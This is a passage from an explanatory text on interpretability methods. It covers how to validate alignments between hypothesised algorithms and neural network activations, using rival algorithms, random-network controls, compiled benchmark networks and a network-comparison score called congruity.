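Restricting the map is the most common safeguard. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) keeps its maps linear partly because of the result of Sutter, Minder and colleagues. The researchers can also compare the size of a linear edit with the changes that ordinary swaps make, and a much larger edit is a warning sign. However, a linear map will miss any variable with a nonlinear code, and the carry shows that even two free dimensions can be too many.

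Testing on unseen inputs catches maps that have memorised their training pairs, as the test with unseen names did, but it doesn't catch parasite features, because the directions they join are real and work on new inputs too. In another of Sutter and Yao's tasks, a map made the model's verdict on a review depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. The nouns and adjectives in the test were new to the map, but the swap still made the intended verdict about 37 times more probable relative to the alternative.

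Scoring rival algorithms is a good defence against both problems. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability at Scale* with Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model had to say "yes" if a price lay between two bounds and "no" otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four algorithms that solve the task perfectly and searched for the best alignment of each with the model. They also measured the IIA of random rotations.

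| Algorithm's variable | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of bounds, stored as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The IIA of 0.72 is close to what a random rotation achieves here, and well below the scores of the two algorithms that compare the price with a bound. The results in the table don't distinguish between those two algorithms, which share a variable. The researchers also say that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, but perhaps not the only one.

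They also tested the alignments in new settings. A rotation fitted on prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars worked equally well for prices between 2.51 and 5.51 dollars, and the alignment for both bounds lost only a few points when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". Changing the answer words is an especially useful test, because an alignment that only pushed the model toward the word "yes" should fail it.

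The rival hypotheses should include absurd ones. If the same search also finds a carry that adds 7, finding a carry that adds 10 is weak evidence. The test is also stronger if the variable has many values and its effect depends on the rest of the receiver's input. A carry has two values and always shifts the answer by 10, so pushing the activations a fixed amount in one direction can imitate it. Such a push couldn't pass the test that swaps the current node between walks on different cycles.

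### Testing the test

A method for detecting algorithms needs to be checked, as a medical test does. It should give high scores to networks that run the algorithm and low scores to networks that don't.

Networks that run a known algorithm have to be built. Tracr compiles programs in RASP, a small programming language designed around what transformers can compute, into transformer weights. Compiled weights tend to be much tidier than trained ones, with each variable in its own part of the state, so a method may work on them but fail on trained networks. InterpBench instead trains networks to implement chosen algorithms, so their weights look more like those of ordinary networks. For looped transformers, the closest match is ALTA, which compiles programs into transformers that share weights across layers. Someone who compiled Bellman–Ford this way would know which round each iteration completes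 and where each estimate is stored. A search for the alignment should recover both, and should score Dijkstra's algorithm lower on swaps where the two algorithms differ.

The hand-built Dijkstra network would be a useful hard case, because a test that assumes one visit per iteration would reject it.

Networks that don't run the algorithm are easier to obtain, since one with random weights will usually do. The two kinds of map give very different results on these networks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' flexible map aligned the name-order algorithm perfectly with random language models. Wu, Geiger and colleagues fitted rotations to a random model of the same design as Alpaca and got an IIA between 0% and 69%, where always giving the most common answer would score 66%. Their search could equally well find a subspace that pushed this random model toward the words "dog" and "give". The match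 fell to 0% in all their tests in new settings, and also on a second random model.

A random network is an easy negative control, though, because it can't do the task at all. A harder control is a network that solves the task in another way. One example is the copy of a language model with one inert neuron, and another would be a looped transformer that learned to answer from the last few relations of a chain. If the test gives either of them a high score for the step-by-step algorithm, a high score on a new network is only weak evidence that it runs that algorithm.

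#### Comparing networks directly

With a collection of networks whose algorithms are known, researchers can also ask whether two networks use the same algorithm without first specifying that algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's hidden states into another's. If two networks use the same algorithm, a network should be no more similar to its own variants than to the other network. Their score, congruity, is near 1 when the two kinds of similarity are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are clearly different.

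To check the score, they hand-coded six transformers in RASP that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two count, and the researchers made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected the similarity among the sorting methods. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, congruity averaged 0.73 within one family of language models, 0.92 within another, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

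One could use the method to compare a trained looped transformer with one compiled to run Bellman–Ford. That would avoid fitting a map to the algorithm's answers, which is where parasite features come from. But the comparison uses a linear measure of similarity, so two networks that store the same variables in very different codes might appear to run different algorithms.
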